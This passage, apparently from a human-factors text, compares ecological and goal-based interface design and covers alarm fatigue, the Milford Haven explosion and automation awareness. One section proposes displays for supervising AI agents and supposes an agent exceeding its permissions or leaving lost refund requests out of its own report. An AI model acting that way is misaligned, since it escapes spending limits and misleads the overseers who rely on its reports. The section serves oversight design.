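The designer could have drawn this display knowing only the two conservation laws, without thinking of wet insulation. The pattern also helps the operator narrow down the cause, because leaking water carries heat away but a faulty flow meter doesn't.

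The display wouldn't reveal contaminated water, which would leave both rectangles intact. The bars are also only as accurate as the meters. If each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, the mass bars could differ by about 0.08 kg a second even with no leak, and the operator couldn't tell a smaller leak from measurement error.

### What follows from the different starting points

In SAOD, the analyst asks experts what they need to know, whereas in EID the analyst works out what the laws of physics and the equipment permit. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) argue in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* that conventional methods explicitly identify only the information people need for anticipated events. If so, a goal-based analysis misses information that the experts don't know they need. For example, an operator who has never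 seen wet insulation has little reason to ask for an energy balance.

In a GDTA, experienced operators may well ask whether inflow matches outflow, especially as the analyst tells them to ignore current displays, but nothing in the procedure ensures that they will. A work domain analysis can also leave things out. If the analyst forgot the tank's overflow pipe, a normal overflow would look like a leak. That mistake would show up as an unexplained imbalance the first time the tank overflowed, whereas a requirement missing from a GDTA chart would produce no such sign.

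EID loses this advantage where there are no physical laws to use. The operators of a maintenance control centre can't use physics to work out which outage matters most, because importance depends on what people want. Experts can explain these priorities in an interview.

The two methods also require different resources. GDTA takes up experts' time, while EID requires engineering knowledge of the process and enough sensors to calculate the balances. If the tank has no flow meter on its inlet, the designer can't draw the mass bars until someone installs one.

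EID displays also require more knowledge from their users. Someone who doesn't know what an energy balance is will see only a crooked rectangle. A novice can act on "the tank will run dry in 20 minutes", the kind of Level 3 statement that SAOD favours. But such a statement helps only with the problem its designer anticipated, while a user who understands the balances can reason about new problems.

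### The Halden control-room experiment

Catherine Burns, Greg Jamieson and colleagues from two Canadian universities worked with the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, to test EID. Six crews from a Swedish boiling-water reactor, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, used a full simulator of their plant. The team published the main results in 2007 and 2008.

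The study compared three sets of displays. The traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's old wall panels, with diagrams of pipes and components. The advanced displays added small trend plots and some graphics that process experts had chosen. The ecological displays came from a work domain analysis. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2013), there were five, covering the turbines, condenser, seawater system, feedwater system and generator, and one included mass balances, temperature profiles and pump curves. The ecological displays did not cover the reactor, so the results concern only the turbine operators. All three sets used the same alarm displays.

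Each crew worked through six scenarios, three that plant procedures could resolve and three that they could not. Crews used each set of displays once in each type of scenario. The researchers scored the period before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it. A process expert watched the operators and gave them up to three points for each item on a list of ideal responses that experts had written beforehand.

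After adjusting for workload, Lau and colleagues found that the ecological displays helped only before the first alarm in scenarios without a procedure. The combined effect of display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and explained 12% of the variation in scores. Once the alarms had started, the differences between displays were negligible, even without a procedure. This result did not support the theory's prediction that EID also helps people solve an unfamiliar problem after they have noticed it.

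The results for situation awareness were similar. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, describes three measures: an inventory of questions about the plant, a set of open questions, and a check for bias in the operators' self-ratings. Kwok concluded that awareness was moderate to good with the ecological displays and comparable with the traditional ones. When the team separated the two types of scenario, it found that the ecological displays improved awareness in events the plant was not designed for, where operators had no procedure to rely on, but not in events where procedures were available.

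These results come from one small experiment with six crews, so each average in the performance analysis rests on six observations. The expert who awarded the points could presumably see which displays the crew was using. But the operators had only about seven hours of training, compared with years of work with conventional displays, so the experiment may understate what EID can do for people who are used to it. Kwok expected awareness to improve with practice, but the experiment did not test this.

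The study also did not compare EID with SAOD, because none of the displays came from a GDTA. Lau and colleagues attribute the benefit of the ecological displays to both the information they contain and the way they present it. A GDTA-based display with equally good graphics might have provided part of the same benefit, and only a test that included one could show how much of the benefit came from the work domain analysis.

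### What later reviews found

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Bennett and Flach (2019) reviewed about 30 years of work on EID and found that it had been "remarkably successful" at improving performance in fields governed by physical laws, such as process control. Researchers had largely ignored fields governed by people's intentions, such as information retrieval, and had seldom tested displays for senses other than sight.

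Some experiments have tested ecological interfaces outside process control. *Integrated System Design*, a paper on cognitive work analysis, lists favourable results in neonatal intensive care, network management, aviation, military command and information retrieval. More recent examples come from driving. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* describes a test of pedestrian warnings projected into the driver's view, in which a virtual shadow worked better than the usual box around the pedestrian.

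Most of this evidence has the same weakness as the Halden experiment. The studies usually compare the new design with an existing interface, which a careful redesign by almost any method might beat. The reviewers are also not neutral, since Bennett and Flach wrote a textbook on this kind of design.

It is also unclear how much the tested interfaces have in common. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) found in *Ecological Interface Design Two Decades On* that 40% of the applications they reviewed did not cite the distinction between skills, rules and knowledge, although it is half of the original theory. A good result for an interface labelled ecological may therefore reveal little about the full method.

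Some doubts about EID come from its own practitioners. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) acknowledge that their own and others' work had raised both concerns about usability and misconceptions about the approach. They would rather keep the general lessons than defend the label, and they expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers focus on helping people think productively.

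### Designs that combine the two

The Halden team recommended adding task-based displays to ecological ones for situations that procedures cover. In the task-based displays Halden had already built, when an operator selects an emergency procedure, one screen guides them through it and another shows the readings that matter most for that event. An operator could follow these screens during a familiar fault and turn to the balances on the ecological displays when the plant's behavior no longer matched the procedure.

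Aviation provides another reason to combine the methods. Van Paassen and colleagues describe an ecological display that helps pilots avoid hitting terrain. It draws the steepest climb the aircraft can sustain, straight ahead or in a turn, against the land in front, so the pilot can see whether the aircraft will clear a ridge. Another display helps pilots plan a whole flight. Each display covers one time span, and van Paassen and colleagues say nobody has yet designed an integrated interface for several. They found it useful to sort their work domain analysis by the time span of the pilot's tasks, which reintroduces tasks into a method that starts by setting them aside.

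Because a GDTA covers the whole job, the designer could use it to decide what belongs on the main screen and when the pilot needs to see it, then use a work domain analysis to find the physical limits behind each decision. In the fuel example, the latest time to leave would stay prominent because pilots ask for it. Beside it, a pair of bars would compare the fuel burned with the fuel gone from the tanks, so pilots could see when that time relies on fuel that is leaking away.

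Halden's Information Rich Design could present either kind of content. It is a graphic style that builds trends into each reading, keeps most of the screen grey and reserves bright colours for warnings. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the style includes no method for identifying what information to show, so a designer still needs an analysis to determine that.

A team with limited money should spend it on work domain analysis if an unforeseen fault could be disastrous and physical laws govern most of what can go wrong, as in a chemical plant. Interviews would be a better use of the money for ambulance dispatch.

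### Using EID to supervise AI agents

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by taking actions with software tools. Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, proposes EID as a way for people to supervise such agents. Instead of a message that the agent is "processing", the supervisor would see a live map with four levels:

- **Functional purpose:** what the person wants
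- **Abstract function:** the agent's planning and its model of causes
- **Generalised function:** the software tools and actions it uses
- **Physical form:** the data and code involved

The agent would have to present its interpretation of the sub-goals for approval before acting, at what Simões-Marques calls "semantic checkpoints". The display would also show how certain the agent was and which options it had rejected. Simões-Marques reports no test with users.

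The proposal borrows the form of the abstraction hierarchy, but its hierarchy mostly describes the agent's plan, whereas the one in the tank example describes the tank itself. A plan can be coherent and still be wrong, just as a controller can hold the water level steady while the tank leaks. If the agent has misunderstood the data, its map of goals will contain the same misunderstanding, and the supervisor will have nothing independent to compare it with.

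A closer equivalent of the mass balance would describe the records, money or files that the agent is working on. Suppose an agent handles 500 refund requests, each of which must end up approved, refused, passed to a person or still waiting. If the totals are 310, 140, 30 and 0, they add up to 480, and 20 requests are unaccounted for. If the approved refunds come to £12,400 but £13,100 has left the account, the other £700 needs explaining. The designer can draw both comparisons as bars, as for the tank, without predicting how the agent might fail. The figures should come from the request queue and the bank, because an agent that has lost track of a request may also leave it out of its report.

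Permissions and spending limits can also serve as constraints, but an agent may be able to break them, unlike physical laws. A tank can't create water, so an imbalance there always means a fault in the equipment, the meters or the designer's model. An imbalance in the refunds could also mean that the agent exceeded its permissions or spending limits. The supervisor needs to know about both faults and violations, and the display should show each limit next to what the agent has done.

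None of these balances would show whether the 310 customers deserved their refunds, because the accounts would still balance if an agent approved every fraudulent claim. The designer would have to ask people who know how to assess claims what information a supervisor needs to judge whether a refund was deserved.

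## Designing alarms and alerts that operators can use

Designers add alarms to alert operators who are looking elsewhere. The International Society of Automation's technical report *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Many signals in control rooms and hospitals don't meet this definition because they require no response, but they still draw attention away from the signals that do.

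### From signal to action

Suppose a heart monitor sounds an alarm for a low heart rate. The nurse has to notice it among the other sounds on the ward, judge whether it is likely to be real, and then look for confirmation, perhaps by feeling the patient's pulse. If the alarm is real, the nurse works out why the heart has slowed and acts. Because the judgement comes before the check, a nurse who decides that the alarm is false may never look for evidence that it is real.

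According to Chemical Engineering Progress (2017), a magazine for process engineers, operators often fail to notice a problem or misidentify its cause. Much less often, they know what to do but make a mistake in doing it, such as turning the wrong valve.

Whether an operator notices a signal depends on its salience (how strongly it draws attention), not on its importance. Salience is misplaced when the signals that draw the most attention are not the most important. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) lists the default settings of the intensive-care monitors at a San Francisco hospital. The monitor beeped once if a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%, but sounded a continuous foghorn tone if the blood-pressure cuff received an invalid command. Nurses could change some of the alarms about patients but none of the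 technical alarms, which the manufacturer had set.

An operator whose expectations already explain a signal has little reason to investigate it. The captain of the DC-8 at Portland, for example, seems to have taken the blinking fuel pump lights as a sign that the flight was going to plan, although the plan was flawed. Operators who have often seen an alarm prove false also have a ready explanation the next time it goes off.

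### Why an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms

Dangerous conditions are usually rare, so even an accurate detector can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a detector makes 100,000 checks, and danger is present in one check in 1,000. If it catches 99% of the dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of the safe checks, it will produce 99 real alarms and 4,995 false ones.

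- Real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2%, are real. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and the detector still catches 99% of the dangers, false alarms fall to about 500, but still only about 17% of alarms are real.

That improvement requires a better detector, such as one that also checks a second sensor. Engineers can reduce false alarms more cheaply by raising the existing detector's alarm threshold, but the detector will then miss more dangers. The table shows how many, assuming that safe and dangerous readings follow bell curves of the same width.

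| False-alarm rate | Dangers missed, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 8 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 100 | 45% |

Raising the threshold from the first row to the second removes about 4,500 false alarms but adds seven missed dangers. The higher threshold could still be safer, even if each danger could kill someone. The first row's figures hold only if the operator responds to every alarm, when there are 50 false ones for each real one. An operator who ignored just one real alarm in ten at the lower threshold would miss about 11 dangers in total, compared with eight for an operator who responded to every alarm at the higher threshold.

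### Alert fatigue in intensive care

Alert fatigue, or alarm fatigue, occurs when people respond less to alerts after many have been false or needed no action. In 2010 a patient at an American medical centre went into cardiac arrest after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

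Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, and the team reports 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that signaled any of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

That percentage covers only those six kinds of alarm. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, by one of Drew's co-workers, reports that the share of real alarms among them ranged from 3.3% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm, to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, which is rapidly fatal without treatment. Because the team studied alarms, its figures don't measure how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

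Even a true alarm may need no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can become dangerous, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Some false alarms came from patients' movements, such as brushing their teeth. Others occurred when the heart's electrical signal was weak in some of the monitor's seven recordings, or leads, but clear in others. Drew and colleagues therefore recommend that monitors use all the leads, which could reduce false alarms without the loss of detection that comes from raising a threshold. They also recommend that monitors prompt nurses to adjust the alarm settings to each patient.

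### Why doctors override medication alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug combinations. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that doctors can override more than 90% of medication alerts, and that overriding can become a habit. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts.

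A doctor who overrides an alert may still have considered it. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most of the alerts it examined were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) suggests that an alert's relevance strongly affects whether clinicians override it. The software warned clinicians when a patient's genes affected how the body processes certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts, or 37%. In 845 of those cases, the patient had taken such a drug before. For the other patients, the figures imply an override rate of about 4%.

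The clinicians probably reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. This reasoning may sometimes be wrong, since the drug can still harm a patient later. But a designer who treated every override as a lapse of attention would make the alert louder, when showing the patient's history beside it might be better.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

In a control room, a single fault can set off hundreds of alarms as its effects spread through the plant. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example and counts the flood as over when the rate drops below five per ten minutes.

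On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several processing units. Staff shut down most of them but kept running the catalytic cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. A valve at the outlet of one of the unit's vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and could escape only through the pressure-relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burned off unwanted gas.

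The flare system could not handle so much liquid. At 13:23 an outlet pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. The blast and fires injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. At one alarm every 2.4 seconds, they could barely have read them, let alone confirmed and diagnosed each one.

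HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failures. The control-room graphics gave no overview of the process, maintenance was inadequate, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. Staff had also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

Fewer alarms in the last 11 minutes might not have prevented the explosion, because liquid had been building up before then. The operators needed to see earlier that more was entering the vessel than leaving it. The investigators recommended displays that summarise the balance of mass and volume, which an ecological interface would also show. Comparing inflow with outflow could have revealed the shut valve even though its indicator was wrong.

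### What the alarm-rate limits rest on

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published its guide EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, in 1999 and released the fourth edition in 2024. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* compares the limits in the original guide with those in the 2009 American standard, ISA-18.2, which ISA updated in 2016.

| Condition | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
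|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than one alarm per ten minutes is the goal; two are manageable; five are probably too many | One or two per ten minutes |
| After an upset | Fewer than ten in the first ten minutes are manageable; more than 20 are hard to cope with | Fewer than ten in any ten minutes |

Many plants have far exceeded these limits. A briefing note from HPOG, an oil and gas industry group on human performance, compares EEMUA's recommended average of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. Peaks ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes.

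The limits came more from experience than from experiments. Metzger's *ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2* traces EEMUA's targets to a survey of industry norms. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group, later supported them with research on how much work operators can handle. Emerson, which sells control systems, also attributes the standards' targets largely to the experience of the companies on the committees.

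Chemical Processing describes two simulator studies that tested the limits directly. In the first, students handled between one and 20 alarms in ten minutes. Their response times were the same at every rate up to ten but longer at 20. In the second, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at each of several higher rates. They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm when 15 arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 arrived. A queue began to form at that rate, as would be expected when ten minutes of alarms take almost 13 minutes to handle.

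The article calls the official limits conservative on this evidence. But the participants had nothing to do except respond to alarms, while real operators also have to run the plant. The studies also measured how fast people handled each alarm, which is weak evidence of whether they understood what was wrong. The consortium that commissioned the studies includes companies that operate plants and would benefit from looser limits. The alarm rate at Milford Haven, 25 a minute, was more than eight times the rate at which the professionals fell behind, so no plausible revision of the limits would have made that flood acceptable.

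*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* provides some support for limiting the rate of alarms. Stanton et al. showed people alarms every one, four or eight seconds and varied the proportion that were targets from 2% to 10%. The rate affected how well people detected the targets, but the proportion did not. False alarms may still matter, because every condition had at least nine irrelevant alarms for each relevant one, and the participants hadn't had years to learn that an alarm is usually wrong.

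### What happens when hospitals reduce alarms

Hospitals have tried to reduce false alarms by training nurses, adjusting alarm settings to each patient and changing procedures. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that after nurses attended workshops, the total number of alarms fell from 694 to 522 and the share that were false fell from 79.5% to 48.9%. These figures imply that true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. Training nurses would not make patients sicker, so the patients, the settings or the observers' judgements probably differed between the two periods, which may also explain some of the apparent improvement.

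*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review published in August 2026, found that alarm-management strategies in nine studies mostly reduced the number of alarms and nurses' fatigue. The studies rarely measured patient outcomes. A 2025 study of anaesthesia staff, *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, also reports less fatigue, but it took place at one site and calls for future work to include patient outcomes.

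*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found that the benefits of measures to reduce noise and alarms varied. Combining several measures had not proved better than using one, and it was unclear how long improvements lasted.

Reducing alarms will probably give hospital staff quieter shifts, but nobody has yet shown that it makes patients safer. A hospital that reduces alarms by raising thresholds could make patients less safe.

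### Testing Endsley's alarm principles

The textbook by Endsley, Bolté and Jones gives nine principles for alarms. The one with the clearest support is that designers should not make people reliant on alarms. They should help operators foresee problems, with alarms as a backup. At Milford Haven, the alarms came too fast to help, and HSE concluded that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on someone responding to an alarm from the control system.

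Designers should remove alarms that need no action as well as false ones. Endsley and colleagues repeat "reduce false alarms" three times in a single principle, and the base-rate arithmetic and the hospital counts justify that emphasis. But the principle is too narrow, because most of the true tachycardia alarms in San Francisco needed no treatment, and many medication alerts were correct but irrelevant.

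Another principle is to set an appropriate trade-off between missed and false alarms, but it gives no method for choosing the alarm threshold. A team needs to estimate the harm from each miss and measure how often operators respond to alarms, because the best threshold depends on both.

The principle of supporting confirmation also fits the evidence. The nurse scientists in San Francisco who later judged which alarms were false could check all seven leads. Nurses on the ward had less evidence because the bedside monitor displayed only two. At Milford Haven, however, the valve's indicator confirmed something untrue, so operators need evidence from a different source, such as the flow beyond the valve.

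There is less evidence for making alarms unambiguous. The San Francisco monitors used two beeps for conditions as different as a pause in the heartbeat and high arterial pressure, so a nurse had to look at the screen to tell them apart. A separate sound for every condition would be hard to learn, and clear text may be enough once an alarm has attracted attention.

Endsley and colleagues also recommend alarms that use more than one sense, provided the signals are consistent. A second signal can reach someone who is looking away, but someone absorbed in another problem may still miss it, as in the experiments by Dehais and colleagues.

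Minimising disruption to other work can conflict with making sure people notice an alert. The hospital in the 2025 assessment of medication alerts showed several kinds only when a doctor pressed a check button. This avoids interrupting a prescription, but a doctor who doesn't press the button won't see those alerts. The approach suits advice better than warnings about serious harm. Designers face the same choice when AI agents need to ask a person for approval.

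The last two principles are to help operators diagnose several alarms together and keep an overview of all the systems in an alarm state. The Milford Haven operators had neither kind of help. That makes both principles plausible, though one accident can't show how much difference they would have made.

### Suppressing, grouping, prioritising and showing trends

Plants usually begin with rationalisation, in which a team reviews each alarm, decides whether it is valid, and sets its priority and threshold. A bulletin on alarm management (NIH, 2022) describes this process and simple ways to quieten an alarm that keeps repeating, such as a deadband. With a deadband, a high-temperature alarm that sounds at 80°C might not clear until the temperature falls to 78°C, so small fluctuations around 80°C don't set it off repeatedly. Rationalisation reduces the average alarm rate, but according to an ISA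 article, it doesn't control alarm floods, when operators most need help.

| Technique | What it can improve | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Removes false or redundant alarms | Hides a real danger or useful information |
| Grouping | Makes a long list quicker to work through | Hides a second fault or separates related alarms |
| Prioritising | Directs attention to the most serious alarms | Operators neglect low priorities, or everything becomes high priority |
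| Trend displays | Let operators act before an alarm sounds | Operators may not look, or may project the trend too far |

An alarm system can use a second sensor to decide which alarms to suppress. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an algorithm by Aboukhalil and colleagues that checked heart-rhythm alarms against blood pressure. It suppressed 59.7% of the false alarms, but also 9.4% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. It suppressed no other true alarms. Many of the suppressed true alarms may not have needed treatment, but a hospital would have to confirm this before using the algorithm.

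During an alarm flood, software can suppress alarms that follow predictably from a known event, such as a low-flow alarm after an operator stops a pump. This is riskier if the pipe downstream has also burst, because the software may attribute the low flow to the stopped pump. Stanton et al. suggest that attempts to reduce alarms have often disappointed because they deprived operators of information. Keeping suppressed alarms in a list that operators can open would reduce this risk, although few would have time to read it during an alarm flood.

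In the simulator study, students who faced 20 alarms in ten minutes responded faster when the display grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them by time. The professionals gained less, although 80% of them preferred the grouped display. They also saw far fewer high-priority alarms, so their results are hard to compare with the students'. Neither display grouped alarms by likely cause, the grouping an operator needs for diagnosis.

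Prioritising works only if high priority is rare. EEMUA recommends giving it to 5% of alarms, but HPOG's figure for actual plants is 35%. An alert can also have so little priority that it serves no purpose. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) found that mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings 54.2% and reminders 0.99% (517 of 52,146). Doctors probably had little choice about mandatory alerts, so these figures don't measure attention alone. The study recommends keeping reminders for low-risk problems because they interrupt doctors less, but so few had any effect that designers could probably remove most of them.

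Trend displays suit problems that develop slowly, such as a vessel that fills over an hour. They help little in a sudden cardiac arrest, where the nurse has no earlier trend to read and must rely on the alarm.

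## Automating tasks while keeping the operator aware

When a computer takes over a task, the person responsible for it may be slow to notice a failure, and then slow to understand it and take back control. Endsley calls this being "out of the loop." Both delays occurred on a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, in 1995, as Endsley recounts in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*. The controller had cleared the crew to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, marked "R" on their map. The crew entered "R" in the flight management system, the computer that navigates the aircraft, but in its database the letter stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá.

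The aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The pilots took more than a minute to notice and several more minutes to work out what had happened. They then turned back towards their course while still descending, and hit a mountain. They knew their altitude, but Endsley found no indication that they knew how close the ground was.

### How operators lose track of automated tasks

Endsley traces the problem to lapses in monitoring, passive processing of information and poor feedback. People are bad at watching for rare events. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from Endsley's office, vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes. Complacency makes this worse. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) quotes the definition used by NASA's incident database, in which complacency rests on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". It is often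 hard to tell beforehand whether the assumption is unjustified. An operator who rarely checks a reliable system may be using the time well on other work until the system fails. The Cali crew were busy with a late change of runway and trusted the computer to fly the route.

An operator can also be out of the loop while paying attention. A pilot who watches a computer navigate can read each position without relating it to the route, which a pilot navigating by hand has to do before deciding where to turn. The pilot who is watching may therefore have Level 1 SA but not Level 2.

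Poor feedback deprives even an attentive operator of information. The display at Cali showed the route clearly from above but not the height of the terrain. In 1987 an MD-80 crashed on takeoff from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The system that should have warned the crew had failed, and its silence didn't reveal the failure, because a working system is also silent when it has nothing to report.

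These causes need different remedies. A better display can provide the missing feedback, but it won't make a passive observer think through the situation. For that, the designer has to leave the operator some of the work.

### Experiments on how much control to leave

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system (software that reasons from specialists' knowledge) and varied how much control people kept. The expert system then failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves.

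People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who kept some control generally did better than those who handed over the whole task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the loss of awareness. Their participants had no second task to distract them, which makes that explanation more plausible. But people who had stopped making the decisions may also have been slow because they were out of practice, so the experiment doesn't show that low awareness caused the whole delay.

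In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) then tested a more detailed set of levels of automation with 30 people in a simulation. They divided a task into four functions and assigned each to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting an option | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
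| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
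| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

During normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out actions, but they performed worse when it helped them generate options. After a failure, they recovered most slowly if they had queued tasks in advance, as in batch processing.

That last result is a reason not to read the table as a scale of risk. Batch processing is only the third level, and the person still makes every decision, but they decide early and have little to do while the computer works through the queue. Pilots who program a whole route before takeoff are in a similar position.

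### The automation conundrum

*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum". As designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less aware of what is happening and less likely to be able to take over. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) explains that adding automation can mean automating more functions, using automation for longer, choosing a higher level of automation, or letting the computer carry out longer sequences of tasks.

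Despite the conundrum, more reliable automation can still be safer overall, depending on how much worse the operator becomes at intervening. Suppose a system needs its operator to intervene 100 times a year, and the operator succeeds 95 times, leaving five accidents. Engineers then improve the system so that it needs help only ten times a year. If the less practised operator now succeeds seven times out of ten, there will be three accidents. If the operator succeeds only four times out of ten, there will be six, more than before the improvement. An engineer who assumed that the operator would still succeed 95% of the time would badly underestimate the accidents in both cases, expecting only one every two years.

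The 2017 paper also sets out a model of how people oversee autonomous systems, and *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) presents the model's main parts. Successful oversight depends on situation awareness, which depends on how operators allocate their attention and how engaged they are in the task. Trust and competing tasks affect attention. The level of automation affects engagement and workload, and the interface determines what operators can find out when they look. Operators need to help a more robust system less often, but they also have more reason to look elsewhere.

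A designer can use the model to trace the causes of a slow takeover. For example, if operators looked at the right display but misunderstood it, reducing their other duties is unlikely to help much. The model doesn't predict how long a takeover will take, so the designer still has to measure that in a simulator.

### Endsley's principles for automation

Endsley wants designers to automate only where necessary, and at the lowest level that meets the need. In *Autonomous Horizons*, this means improving the interface first. If a crew is overloaded because it has to calculate how long the aircraft can wait, displaying that time may remove the need for software that decides when to divert.

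The same reasoning favours automating the processing of information before automating decisions. Software that combines fuel, weather and distance saves the crew some arithmetic but leaves them to judge what to do. If it also chooses the airport, the crew no longer have to make that judgement and lose much of their reason to study the situation.

To keep operators engaged, designers should let them decide when to use automation and involve them at each step, instead of having them queue many steps in advance. Endsley allows exceptions when a person can't respond in time. For instance, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system takes control at the last possible moment, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot.

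Designers should also limit the number of modes and make the current one obvious. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg, possibly because the crew had confused two descent modes. They may have intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but got a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 820 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as they expected. A display of the predicted path against the terrain would have shown this mistake more clearly than a small label naming the mode.

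The Cali accident illustrates the related principle of consistency. To enter the correct beacon, the crew had to know that the map and the computer used "R" differently. A confirmation screen reading "Romeo, near Bogotá" would have given them a chance to notice the mistake, but designers can't rely on busy people to read confirmations.

Operators also need support when control passes between them and the automation. Endsley's slides cover engaging the automation and unexpected returns to manual control, and list "boundary conditions" among the things an interface should make salient. If software can detect that it is approaching the limit of what it can handle, it should warn the operator before reaching that limit, so that the operator has time to look at the situation before having to act.

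Transparency means showing in real time what an automated system perceives, is doing and will do. *Autonomous Horizons* recommends showing the system's goals, assumptions, current and planned actions, and how much confidence to place in its data. It also advises against software that directs attention to selected items unless it is highly reliable, because operators struggle to compensate for bad cues. This is a reason to be cautious about fading less threatening aircraft, although the technique worked well in the air-defence study.

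Some of these principles conflict. Involving the operator at every step takes time, which may be scarce when automation would be most useful. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, pointed out in 1983 that automation often helps least when workload is highest. At Cali, the crew accepted a different runway and then had to find new charts and reprogram the route in many steps. Endsley recommended eliminating such reprogramming in critical phases of flight or making it much simpler, which would help the crew stay engaged without adding to their work.

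### Why advice can make a decision worse

Software that recommends an action affects how the operator decides, even though the decision still seems to be the operator's. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley writes that people first take the recommendation as their starting point (anchoring), then gather information to test it, often favouring what confirms it.

Suppose storms have closed an airliner's destination and the software recommends airport B. The crew checks B's weather and runway, finds both acceptable and diverts there. The checks are correct, but the crew never compares B with airport A, which is closer and has just reopened. Without the recommendation, they would have had to look at both airports.

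Advice can also slow the crew down, because they have to evaluate it along with everything else. According to the U.S. Air Force, a faulty aid makes mistakes more likely, and aids that critique a person's decision work much better than aids that recommend one. A critiquing aid comments only after the person has formed a plan, so it can't bias that plan. It can also run fast simulations of the plan to find problems, which computers are good at.

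| Type of support | What the crew sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Divert to B" | The crew checks only B |
| Ranked list | B first, A second | The crew anchors on the first item |
| Consequences | Arrival time, fuel left and weather at A and B | A wrong assumption affects every figure |
| Critique | The crew chooses B, and the software warns that B is running out of parking space | The crew takes silence as approval |

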